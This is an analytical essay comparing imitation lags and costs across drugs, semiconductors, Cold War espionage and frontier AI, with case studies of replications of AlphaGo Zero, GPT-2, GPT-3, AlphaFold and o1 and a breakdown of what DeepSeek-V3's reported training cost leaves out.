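Some older technologies have dated records of the kind that AI developers keep private. American regulators record the day they approve each drug, chip makers announce when they start production, and East Germany's secret police logged the date of every report its informants sent from the West. Researchers can use these records to calculate lags in years and, in some cases, to tell whether a follower copied the leader or was already working on the same thing.

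### Drugs that were already in trials

When a company finds a new way to treat a disease, similar drugs usually follow. Prozac, for example, won American approval in December 1987, and Zoloft, which works in the same way, won it four years later. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) identified 72 classes of similar drugs that began between 1960 and 1998. The median time from the first drug in a class to the second fell from 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that began between 1995 and 1998.

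The sample includes only classes that had a second drug by 2003, which makes the recent lags look shorter than they were. A drug from 1997 whose first competitor arrived in 2008 would not appear. DiMasi and Paquette searched for such cases and found five recent drugs that had no competitor yet but had a similar drug in trials. If all five eventually had a competitor, the median for 1995 to 1998 would rise only from 1.2 to 1.7 years, so most of the decline is real.

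Lags have shortened in other industries too. DiMasi and Paquette cite a study of 46 innovations by Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort, in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from about 33 years around 1900 to just under 3.5 years for 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort attributed this mainly to four changes, of which only the first two involve leakage: skilled workers became more mobile, technical information spread faster, more foreign firms were able to enter, and markets grew.

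A company can't copy a new drug in 1.2 years, because development takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval. The followers must have started much earlier. The table shows what share of them had reached each stage before regulators approved the first drug in the class.

| Stage already reached | 1960s | 1970s | 1980–84 | 1985–89 | 1990–94 | 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 32% | 45% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
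| Tested in people | 17% | 27% | 50% | 67% | 92% | 96% |
| In final (phase III) trials | 3% | 13% | 11% | 39% | 45% | 67% |

Each percentage is based on only 12 to 42 drugs, but the trend is clear. In many recent cases, the follower had entered human trials before the drug that reached the market first. DiMasi and Paquette concluded that these companies were racing one another rather than imitating a proven success.

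*Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) again found that most followers were already in development when the first drug was approved. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive reported that, for 2005 to 2011, 90 percent of later drugs had begun human trials or applied to begin them in the United States before the first approval. All three analyses come from a centre at Tufts University that receives part of its funding from drug companies, and DiMasi has consulted for the industry. The conclusion suits companies that critics accuse of wasting money on "me-too" drugs. But approval dates are public, and the change since the 1960s is too large for a few doubtful development dates to explain.

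A more serious problem is that by the time a drug is approved, the leader has usually filed patents, published papers and run trials for years. A company that read about the leader's compound and synthesised a relative of it a year later would count as a racer in these data, even though it had learned a great deal from the leader. The dates rule out the possibility that most recent followers waited for a finished product, but they don't rule out earlier leakage. A better test would compare when each follower began work with when the leader first disclosed its compound.

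Rival drugs can reach the market within months of each other without one being copied from the other. Merck's Vioxx was approved in May 1999, less than five months after Celebrex, the first drug in its class. Both companies had built on published research about the enzyme that the drugs block, and Merck would very probably have launched Vioxx at about the same time if Celebrex had never existed. A race modeller who saw only the two approval dates might infer a high leakage parameter, though the true value could have been close to zero.

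### Copying an approved drug

A generic drug is a true copy of the original, with the same active ingredient. Since 1984, American law has made it easier for generic makers to rely on the original's trials instead of repeating them. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that a generic takes three to five years to develop and costs $1 million to $5 million. For a biosimilar, which is a near-copy of a drug produced in living cells, it estimated eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million.

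In 2016 DiMasi and two colleagues estimated that developing an original drug costs almost $2.6 billion, or about $1.4 billion excluding the cost of tying up money during development. Both figures include failed projects. Developing a generic costs less than 0.4 percent of the $1.4 billion figure, and developing a biosimilar costs 7 to 14 percent of it. These ratios are rough because they combine estimates from different years and use one average for all original drugs.

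The difference between generics and biosimilars comes largely from how much a competitor can learn from the product. A chemist can work out the exact structure of the small molecule in an ordinary pill. A protein is far larger, and its details depend on the cells that produce it and the conditions they grow in, which the original manufacturer keeps secret. The biosimilar's developer has to invent its own process and adjust it until the result matches. Regulation adds to the cost, but probably not most of it. In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to stop requiring trials that compare the effectiveness of most biosimilars with the original's, and estimated that such trials cost $24 million on average.

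A low imitation cost ratio doesn't imply a short lag. Generic drugs are the cheapest imitations in any of these industries, but patents kept them off the market for an average of 11 to 12 years after the original drug's launch, which is one of the longest lags.

### How chip technology crossed borders

The United States led the semiconductor industry from the start. *Contributions of the Electronic Semiconductor Technology to the U.S. and Some Other Parts of the World Economy*, a paper in the CIA's archive, counted 19 pivotal innovations in the field and traced all but one to the United States. In his 1971 book *International Diffusion of Technology*, the economist John Tilton measured how long other countries took to start producing new semiconductor devices. On average, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan lagged by roughly two to three years.

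These followers had a lot of help. McNicol (1974), reviewing Tilton in *Book Reviews*, observed that firms adopting an innovation seldom repeat the whole process that produced it. Japanese firms began by making transistors under American licences and sent thousands of researchers to visit American plants and attend conferences. Tilton's lags are therefore a guide to how long imitation takes when the leader is willing to sell its knowledge, and probably understate how long a follower would take without that help.

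Tilton's measure also doesn't distinguish between domestic and foreign-owned factories. If an American company opened a plant in Britain, Britain's lag ended, even if no British firm had learned anything. *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry* (Lake, 1976) addressed this by recording when individual British and American firms began selling 20 innovations in Britain. It was still sometimes hard to tell which firm was first, because several had developed the same thing in parallel. For example, Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild independently invented the integrated circuit within months of each other.

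European chip makers lagged partly by choice. They sold mostly to makers of radios and televisions, where germanium transistors worked well. American firms had military customers who wanted small devices that used little power, so they switched to silicon sooner. The European firms were behind when silicon later became standard.

### Learning from a rival's production

Chip makers improve with practice. Early in production, as many as 90 percent of the chips of a new type may be defective, while an experienced manufacturer can get this below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 to estimate how much firms also learn from their rivals' practice. They defined a firm's experience as

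E = Q_i + α(Q_c − Q_i) + γ(Q_w − Q_c)

- Q_i is the number of chips of that generation the firm has made so far.
- Q_c is the number that all firms in its country have made, including the firm itself.
- Q_w is the number that all firms in the world have made.
- α is how much the firm learns from a chip made by a domestic rival, compared with one of its own.
- γ is the same for a chip made by a foreign rival.

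Each doubling of experience cut production costs by about 20 percent. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. It learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. But the rest of the world had typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so most firms got more of their total experience from their rivals' production than from their own.

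Suppose a leading foreign producer has made 60 million chips and a newcomer has made none. With γ at 0.32, the newcomer starts with as much experience as if it had made 19.2 million chips. Its costs are about 44 percent higher than the leader's if it has the same machines and is otherwise similar.

Irwin and Klenow inferred production costs from prices and market shares, using an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. Other plausible assumptions gave averages from 0.19 to 0.35 for α and from 0.23 to 0.40 for γ. The data omit any firm that tried and failed to make these chips, so the estimates probably overstate how much an arbitrary follower could learn. The estimates also don't show how knowledge passed between firms. Some of it may have come through joint ventures or hiring, in which case the follower paid for part of it.

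Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, also found significant spillovers in EPROMs, another type of memory chip, although firms learned mostly from their own production. Irwin and Klenow found an economically important carryover of experience from one generation of chips to the next in only two of seven generations, while Gruber found carryover to be widespread. Without carryover, followers get a fresh chance every few years, because the leader's experience gives it no advantage in the next generation.

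### Chinese chip makers without the best machines

China's largest chip maker, SMIC, trails the Taiwanese company TSMC and cannot buy the best equipment that TSMC uses. TSMC began mass production of its "7-nanometre" generation of chips in 2018. (The name labels the generation and no longer refers to a measurement on the chip.) TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that comparable SMIC chips were on sale by 2021, a lag of about three years. A first sale doesn't show how many of the chips worked or what they cost, so the lag in large-scale production was probably longer.

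TSMC moved on to 5-nanometre chips in 2020. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone processor made by SMIC and found that it came closer to that generation but still did not pack its components as tightly as TSMC's or Samsung's 5-nanometre chips. SMIC was therefore more than five years behind TSMC at this level. By then TSMC was starting to produce 2-nanometre chips.

The lag grew largely because the newer generations are very hard to make without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC has instead used older machines and exposed each layer several times, which costs more and causes more defects.

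Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year. It had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the technology first produced commercial chips in 2019. If the Chinese project succeeds in 2030, it will have taken about five years to get from prototype to working chips, compared with ASML's eighteen years to commercial chips, but China will still be eleven years behind.

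### What the Stasi's reports were worth

Theft is usually much harder to study than licensing or legal copying, because neither the thief nor the victim publishes records. East Germany is an exception, because a database kept by the Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. Many of the informants were ordinary engineers at West German companies.

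Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used keywords to assign each item of stolen information to one or more of 16 industries. For each industry, they compared the flow of stolen information with later changes in the productivity gap between West and East Germany, where productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used. They controlled for patenting in both countries, the initial size of the gap, lasting differences between industries, and shocks that affected all industries.

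Industries that received more information caught up more. If the flow was one standard deviation larger, the gap narrowed by about 7 percent over three years.

This estimate could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson predicted the flow of information using informants' placements in 1970, which the Stasi could not have chosen in response to later events. They also looked at industries where productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave somewhat larger estimates than the original, but the differences were not statistically significant. Stolen information also had no clear effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive it. The results seem fairly robust, although measuring productivity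 in a planned economy without market prices is partly guesswork.

Espionage had a modest total effect on East German productivity, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. Figures in the working paper version of the study imply a reduction of about 6 percent. According to the working paper, East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989. Without espionage, it would have been about 30 percent by the published estimate or 33 percent by the working paper's.

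Espionage had a larger effect in electronics, the Stasi's main target. East German productivity in electronics still fell from 21 percent of the West German level in 1972 to 19 percent in 1989, but the working paper estimates that it would have fallen to 15 percent without spying.

Most of the stolen information seems to have been useless. Stasi officers graded many of the reports, and the 2.8 percent of graded reports that they called "very valuable" had by far the largest effect on productivity. The two-thirds that they graded as average had no detectable effect. Reports in one of the lower grades also seemed to help, so the grades were an imperfect guide. Because the reports varied so much in value, the number of leaks would be a poor measure of how much useful information leaked.

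Espionage was most effective in the industries where East Germany was closest to the West. The estimated effect in the closest quarter of industries was about twelve times that in the most distant quarter, where it was not statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, since East German engineers could presumably make better use of designs that were only slightly ahead of their own. In a race model with a constant diffusion rate, by contrast, the further behind a follower is, the more it gains from leakage each month. Such a model could greatly overstate what a follower that is far behind gains from theft.

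The spying also seems to have reduced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper's simulation, a recovery in East German patenting would have offset about a quarter of the productivity lost by giving up espionage. Patents are an imperfect measure of research here, because a company could hardly patent a stolen design, but the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files. In an article excerpted by the security news site OODA Loop, Meyersson described espionage as "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for becoming a world leader.

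East Germany's experience is evidence against Cohen and Levinthal's idea that spillovers can encourage a follower's own research, at least when a state can order its engineers to copy. In that case, a modeller who holds the follower's research fixed would overstate the benefit of theft.

East Germany's spying cost little relative to its benefit, which Glitz and Meyersson put at around 7.3 billion Deutschmarks a year in 1988. The last head of its foreign intelligence service gave the yearly operating budget as 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million Deutschmarks. That figure may leave out some costs, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred to change the conclusion.

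### Soviet chips and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union copied Western chips for decades, using stolen samples and documents and equipment bought through front companies. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes a 1985 CIA study which found that Soviet factories regularly produced replicas of Intel and Motorola microprocessors, but about five years after the originals. The Soviet bloc also copied IBM's System/360 computer, announced in 1964, but the copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its successor.

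More generally, according to a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, technology the Soviets stole often led to technical dead ends, and the chips fit that description. Engineers can photograph a chip's circuits layer by layer, but the photographs don't show how pure the chemicals were or how the manufacturer set its machines. By the time Soviet factories had worked this out, the original was obsolete. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a copy five years late has less than a fifth as many as the newest chip. East Germany had the same trouble. According to Macrakis, it reverse-engineered the IBM 360 but got stuck in the 1980s when it tried to make its own advanced memory chip.

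Spying helped the Soviet atomic bomb project more. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this information, which implies that spying saved two or three years. Other historians estimate one or two.

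Nobody can check an estimate of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program, because it depends on how quickly Soviet physicists would have solved the same problems on their own. They were clearly capable of solving them, since in 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American one. Espionage also could not supply uranium. The Soviet Union had very little at first and had to find and mine it, then build reactors and plants to turn it into plutonium. This work probably affected the date of the first test more than any gap in knowledge did.

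The bomb was an easier target for imitation than microprocessors because an old bomb design remained useful. The Soviet Union had a usable nuclear weapon in 1949 by copying the 1945 design, but copying a five-year-old microprocessor left the country five years behind.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these industries with frontier AI. The last column gives the likely effect of each feature on how far AI followers trail.

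| Feature | Drugs | Chips | Frontier AI | Effect on the AI lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory delay | Years of trials, and patents that hold back generics | Export controls on machines | No comparable trials, but export controls on chips | Down, except where export controls apply |
| Tacit process knowledge | Little for pills, much for biologics | A great deal | A great deal, but much of it is in code | Up compared with generics, down compared with chips |
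| Scarce equipment | Rarely decisive | Lithography machines from one supplier | Large numbers of advanced chips | Up, mainly for Chinese developers |
| Inspectable product | Yes | Circuits visible, process hidden | Outputs visible, and sometimes the weights | Down |
| Pace of the frontier | Slow | Fast | Very fast | Unclear in months, but each month costs more capability |

Regulation affects the lag differently depending on whom it delays. Drug trials delay both leaders and followers, so they don't necessarily lengthen the lag, and may even shorten it because rivals can learn about a drug years before it goes on sale. Patents delay only the follower, which is why generics take more than a decade to arrive. AI developers face no approval process as long as drug trials, and patents do little to stop their competitors. Export controls on chips are the closest equivalent to a patent, since they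 slow some followers but not the leader.

Training a model, like making a chip or a biologic, depends on unpublished know-how. But chip production also depends on the particular factory. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who regularly compared yields at plants in Germany and Vermont to find out why results differed for the same memory chip. Training code should run much the same way in any data centre with suitable chips. A follower that obtained the code would therefore need less time to make it work than the Soviet Union needed for a stolen chip design.

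Equipment, by contrast, lengthens the lag, because AI developers need enormous numbers of advanced chips and Chinese developers can't freely buy the best ones. But the lag in chip making does not carry over to AI in full. If Chinese chips are five years behind, Chinese AI models may be much less than five years behind, because a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, which takes more money and electricity, or by renting computing power abroad. SMIC could not make up for a missing lithography machine so easily.

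Competitors can learn more from an AI model than from a chip. They can modify an open-weight model or distil a closed one. A chipmaker gets nothing comparable from taking apart a rival's chip, and it can't improve its manufacturing process by running one. This is the strongest reason in the table to expect a shorter imitation lag in AI than in semiconductors.

A given lag puts a follower at a greater disadvantage when the frontier moves faster. A five-year lag was enough to make Soviet microprocessors obsolete, and AI models become outdated much faster. Stolen weights would be most valuable in the first few months. It is harder to say whether the frontier's speed also changes the lag in months. A follower that needs a fixed time to copy each advance will stay the same number of months behind, however fast the leader moves.

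A fast-moving frontier also makes it hard to tell copying from parallel work. The leading AI developers resemble the drug companies of the 1990s more than the Soviet chip industry. They draw on the same published research, buy similar chips and often pursue the same ideas before any of them has released a product. If two of them launch similar models three months apart, the second probably began its project before the first one's launch. As with Vioxx, the short lag would be weak evidence of leakage. It would be more informative to know when each project began and when its team first heard what the rival was doing, but AI developers rarely publish either date.

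## What it has cost to replicate landmark AI results

Some teams announce that they will reproduce another laboratory's AI system, so there is no need to guess from launch dates whether they were copying. These teams also tend to publish more about their hardware and mistakes than commercial developers do.

The cost reported for an AI result can be either the run cost or the programme cost. The run cost is the price of the computing for the final training run. The programme cost adds everything that led up to that run, including experiments, failed attempts, salaries and data. An imitation cost ratio in Mansfield's sense requires the programme cost of both the original and the imitation, and AI developers hardly ever publish it.

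### Go programs built from a paper

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017 (DeepMind 2017). The program had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and after three days it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind published the method in detail but did not release the code or the trained network.

Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, noted that attempts to replicate the original AlphaGo had not succeeded. The program learned from hundreds of thousands of expert games, which outsiders could not easily get. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, so an imitator needed only enough computing power.

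In *Zero performance*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto calculated that his machine needed about 9.3 seconds to produce a training move, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. At roughly 200 moves a game, his machine would take 1,700 years to play DeepMind's 29 million games. Pascutto wrote the software anyway, published it as *Leela Zero*, and asked volunteers to run it on their computers.

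Facebook had enough hardware to replicate DeepMind's result alone. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Facebook released it in May 2018, six and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. Because the team had changed the code during training, Facebook itself could not reproduce the prototype. For the final version, published in February 2019, Facebook used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for 16 days. DeepMind's papers had left out several settings, such as one that controls how readily the program explores unfamiliar moves, so Tian and colleagues had to choose their own. They considered the result arguably comparable to DeepMind's network of the same size, but nobody could play the two against each other because DeepMind never released its network.

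DeepMind did not disclose how many machines it used either. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) inferred the number from DeepMind's paper. Playing 4.9 million games of 211 moves in 72 hours, at 0.4 seconds a move, takes about 1,595 machines with four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) each. At Google's rental price, the three-day run would cost about $3 million and a 40-day run about $35 million.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimated that Facebook's run took 74 GPU-years. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $1.6 million, a little over half the estimated cost of DeepMind's three-day run, which trained a network of the same size. Both figures are the cost of renting chips for the run, though the chips were different.

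Wu's own program, KataGo, beat Facebook's after using only 1.4 GPU-years, worth about $31,000 at the same price. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a Jane Street blog post about the project, says that *Leela Zero* had needed more than a year of donated computing to reach the top level. KataGo was so much cheaper mainly because Wu had improved the method, for example by having the program search deeply on only some of its moves. A modeller who counted KataGo as a copy of AlphaGo Zero would get a cost ratio of about 1 percent and mistake Wu's inventions for leakage.

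### GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2026

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but at first withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared misuse. It also did not release the training data or training code.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a model of the same size within four months. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project had taken him 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google lent him the chips for the main run, which lasted about a week and would have cost up to $86,000 at Google's list price. Former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy has estimated that OpenAI's own run cost about $43,000 in 2019 prices. Leahy's replication therefore cost about 2 percent as much as the original in cash, or up to twice as much at list prices.

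Leahy later warned on the project's code page that his model performed worse than the original and that he had been unable to find out why. He had guessed parts of the training setup, collected his own data, and used a different optimisation algorithm because the standard one needed too much memory.

Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, did better that August, six months after the announcement. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and estimated that the training run cost $50,000. They had tried several times to get details from OpenAI but failed.

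The $50,000 is slightly more than Karpathy's estimate for the original, so the students saved nothing on the final run. Any savings would have been on the research, and neither side estimated what that cost.

Brown graduate students built and released a replacement for OpenAI's secret dataset. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), the replacement became an industry standard because OpenAI never published the original. One replication can therefore make later ones cheaper.

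In July 2024 Karpathy trained a full-size GPT-2 with llm.c, his own training software, in 24 hours on eight GPUs for $672, though tests of the model's quality were incomplete (Best of AI, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)*, 2024). In January 2026 his nanochat project beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after about three hours of training, for $73. That is about 600 times less than the original run cost, but it is weak evidence about imitation in 2019, because training costs had since fallen for everyone. The $73 also excludes Karpathy's time and the experiments he and others ran to find the improvements. The original model had been free since November 2019, when OpenAI released the full version.

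### GPT-3 and the two years to OPT

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and the rough composition of its training data in May 2020, but sold access to the model without releasing the weights. Researchers at Meta set out to match GPT-3 and published OPT-175B two years later (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*).

Training was difficult for Meta even though it had a published design to follow and open-source training software from NVIDIA. Over two months, hardware failures on the 992 GPUs led to at least 35 manual restarts. Training also became unstable several times, and the team would then go back to an earlier saved version and lower the learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each step. The team also briefly tried a different optimisation algorithm.

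*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates both the cost of each training run and the total computing cost, which includes experiments and failed runs.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $12 million | $1.7 million | 0.14 |
| All computing | $49 million | $6 million | 0.12 |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 0.44 |

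The 90 percent range for the cost of GPT-3's final run is $5 million to $33 million, so the first ratio could be from about 0.05 to 0.34. Much of the saving came from Meta's newer GPUs, which were up to six times as efficient. The estimates assume that each project spent three to four times as much on all its computing as on the final run. This assumption makes the first two ratios similar, so the ratios are poor evidence on whether a replicator avoids the original's failed experiments.

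Salaries matter less for models like GPT-3 than they did for GPT-2. For an average project of this kind, Rethink Priorities put labour at $1.7 million and total computing at about 16 times as much. But skilled staff reduce the cost of computing. Rethink Priorities estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 on a computing budget of $2 million, but that four people with two years of experience between them could have done it with $10 million, because the larger budget would have covered more mistakes.

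Whether OPT matched GPT-3 depends on the standard. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 16 language tests with no worked examples in the prompt. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three, and both models had erratic results on the other three. With examples in the prompt, OPT trailed GPT-3 on average. Rethink Priorities, which defined replication as coming within 2 percent on the same benchmarks, counted OPT as a success. Jingfeng Yang, in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), called it a failure because it did not reach GPT-3's published performance across a wider range of tasks. Yang suspected the data in particular, since OpenAI had trained a classifier to remove poor text and Meta had no equivalent.

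BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, followed in July 2022. A large international collaboration trained it with more than $3 million of computing from French research agencies. Its developers wanted a multilingual model rather than a copy, so its weaker English results aren't evidence of a failed replication.

### AlphaFold, first from a talk and then from a paper

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein structure prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020. For the next seven months, outsiders had little more than a conference presentation to work from. A group at the University of Washington used that limited information and its own long experience to build RoseTTAFold, which it published in July 2021. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2.

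DeepMind published its full method that same month, with the trained model and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. The OpenFold project, a collaboration of academics and companies, rebuilt the training code and released a model of about the same accuracy in June 2022, 19 months after the contest and 11 months after the paper. OpenFold's published training data include structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so the project used some of the original model's outputs as well as its published method.

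AlphaFold 2's final training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which would cost roughly $34,000 at the list price used in Karpathy's GPT-2 estimate. DeepMind had worked on protein folding for years with a large team, so the whole programme must have cost many times that. Among these cases, this may be the largest gap between the cost of a training run and the cost of the programme that produced it.

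DeepMind published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but did not release the code until November, and then only for non-commercial use. Within a week, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model that they had already trained and that reached similar accuracy on their tests. OpenFold published a preview of its own version in October 2025, but it did not yet match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule.

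### OpenAI's o1 and the cheap reasoning models

OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that more training and longer reasoning both improved results. It did not disclose the details of the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

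DeepSeek released R1's weights and an account of its training in January 2025. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, places R1's reasoning on par with o1's. R1 came four months after o1's preview, but only about six weeks after the December version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. DeepSeek had also published the learning algorithm behind R1 in early 2024, before o1 existed. It probably learned from o1 that the approach was worth scaling up, rather than copying o1's design. Whether it also trained on OpenAI's outputs is disputed.

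In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000. This excludes the $5.6 million it took to train the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI has not published what o1 cost.

Much cheaper imitations followed within weeks. TinyZero, a Berkeley project, reproduced R1's training method on a simple number puzzle for less than $30. For s1, a Stanford-led group trained an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked answers from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on some sets of competition mathematics problems.

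The seven GPU-hours used to train s1 cost perhaps $20, but they covered only the last step. Nearly all of s1's ability came from earlier work that two other companies had paid for. Alibaba's base model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed.

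### The replications compared

In the table, months run from the first announcement of the original. Costs are run costs unless marked otherwise.

| Original | Replication | Months | Worked from | Replication cost | Original cost | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | ELF OpenGo | 6 (prototype), 16 (final) | Paper | About $1.6 million | About $3 million | Probably |
| AlphaGo Zero | Leela Zero | More than 12 | Paper | Donated computing | As above | Top level, no direct test |
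| GPT-2 | Leahy | 4 | Paper with gaps | €600–800 in cash, chips lent | About $43,000 | No |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 | Paper with gaps | About $50,000 | About $43,000 | Roughly |
| GPT-2 | llm.c | 65 | Paper and weights | $672 | About $43,000 | Incomplete tests |
| GPT-2 | nanochat | 83 | Paper, weights and later research | $73 | About $43,000 | Yes, on 22 tests |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 | Paper with gaps | $1.7 million | $12 million | Disputed |
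| GPT-3 | BLOOM | 25 | Paper with gaps | More than $3 million (grant) | $12 million | No, but not a close copy |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | 7 | Hints | Unknown | About $34,000 | Nearly |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | 19 | Paper, weights and some outputs | Unknown | About $34,000 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1 | 6 | Paper | Unknown | Unknown | Roughly |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Hints, perhaps outputs | $0.3 million, plus $5.6 million for the base model | Unknown | Yes, in reasoning |
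| o1 (preview) | s1 | 4 | Another developer's outputs | About $20, plus the base model | Unknown | On some mathematics tests |

Teams that worked from hints were no slower than teams that had a paper. Working from hints, DeepSeek took four months and the RoseTTAFold group took seven, while Meta took 23 months with a published design. These cases are too few and too different to show that a published method doesn't help. The groups that worked from hints were already experts with related projects under way, while many of those that followed a paper were students, volunteers or latecomers. Cohen and Levinthal would call the first groups' advantage absorptive capacity. Rethink Priorities concluded that the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of expertise.

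Having the system itself makes a much bigger difference to the cost. Tanksley and Wunsch judged that having DeepMind's code and trained network would have cut the cost of replicating its results by several orders of magnitude. Training on a system's outputs can be nearly as cheap, as it was for s1, but it requires starting with a capable model.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

The best-known cost figure in AI is the $5.576 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for the full training of DeepSeek-V3. This is the cost of 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went to the main stage of learning from text. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes.

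*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but a rough check suggests that the GPU-hour figure is believable for what it covers. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the GPU-hours for the main stage, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each GPU. This is roughly a third of the chip's maximum at the usual 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

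The compute left out of a cost estimate could easily exceed the compute included. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a new design for language models, is unusual in disclosing both. Its largest training runs took 620 GPU-hours each. All the reported experiments together took 3,700, and unreported experiments took another 7,000. Depending on what is counted, the project used 620, 3,700 or 10,700 GPU-hours.

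Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, shows how this affects a cost ratio. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta's model performed similarly or worse and took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train. The table uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour for both models, although Meta's chips were better. It assumes that each company's total computing cost was four times the cost of its training run, as in the estimate for GPT-3, and adds an invented $50 million for each company's salaries and data.

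| What the ratio compares | DeepSeek | Meta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | $5.6 million | $61.7 million | 0.09 |
| All computing | $22.3 million | $246.7 million | 0.09 |
| All computing, salaries and data | $72.3 million | $296.7 million | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek's final run, all of Meta's computing | $5.6 million | $246.7 million | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek's whole programme, Meta's final run | $72.3 million | $61.7 million | 1.17 |

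Including the cost of experiments doesn't change the ratio if both companies spend the same multiple of their training run cost on them. Including salaries and data raises the ratio, because those costs don't shrink along with the training run. The last two rows mix definitions of cost, and the ratio ranges from 2 percent to more than 100 percent.

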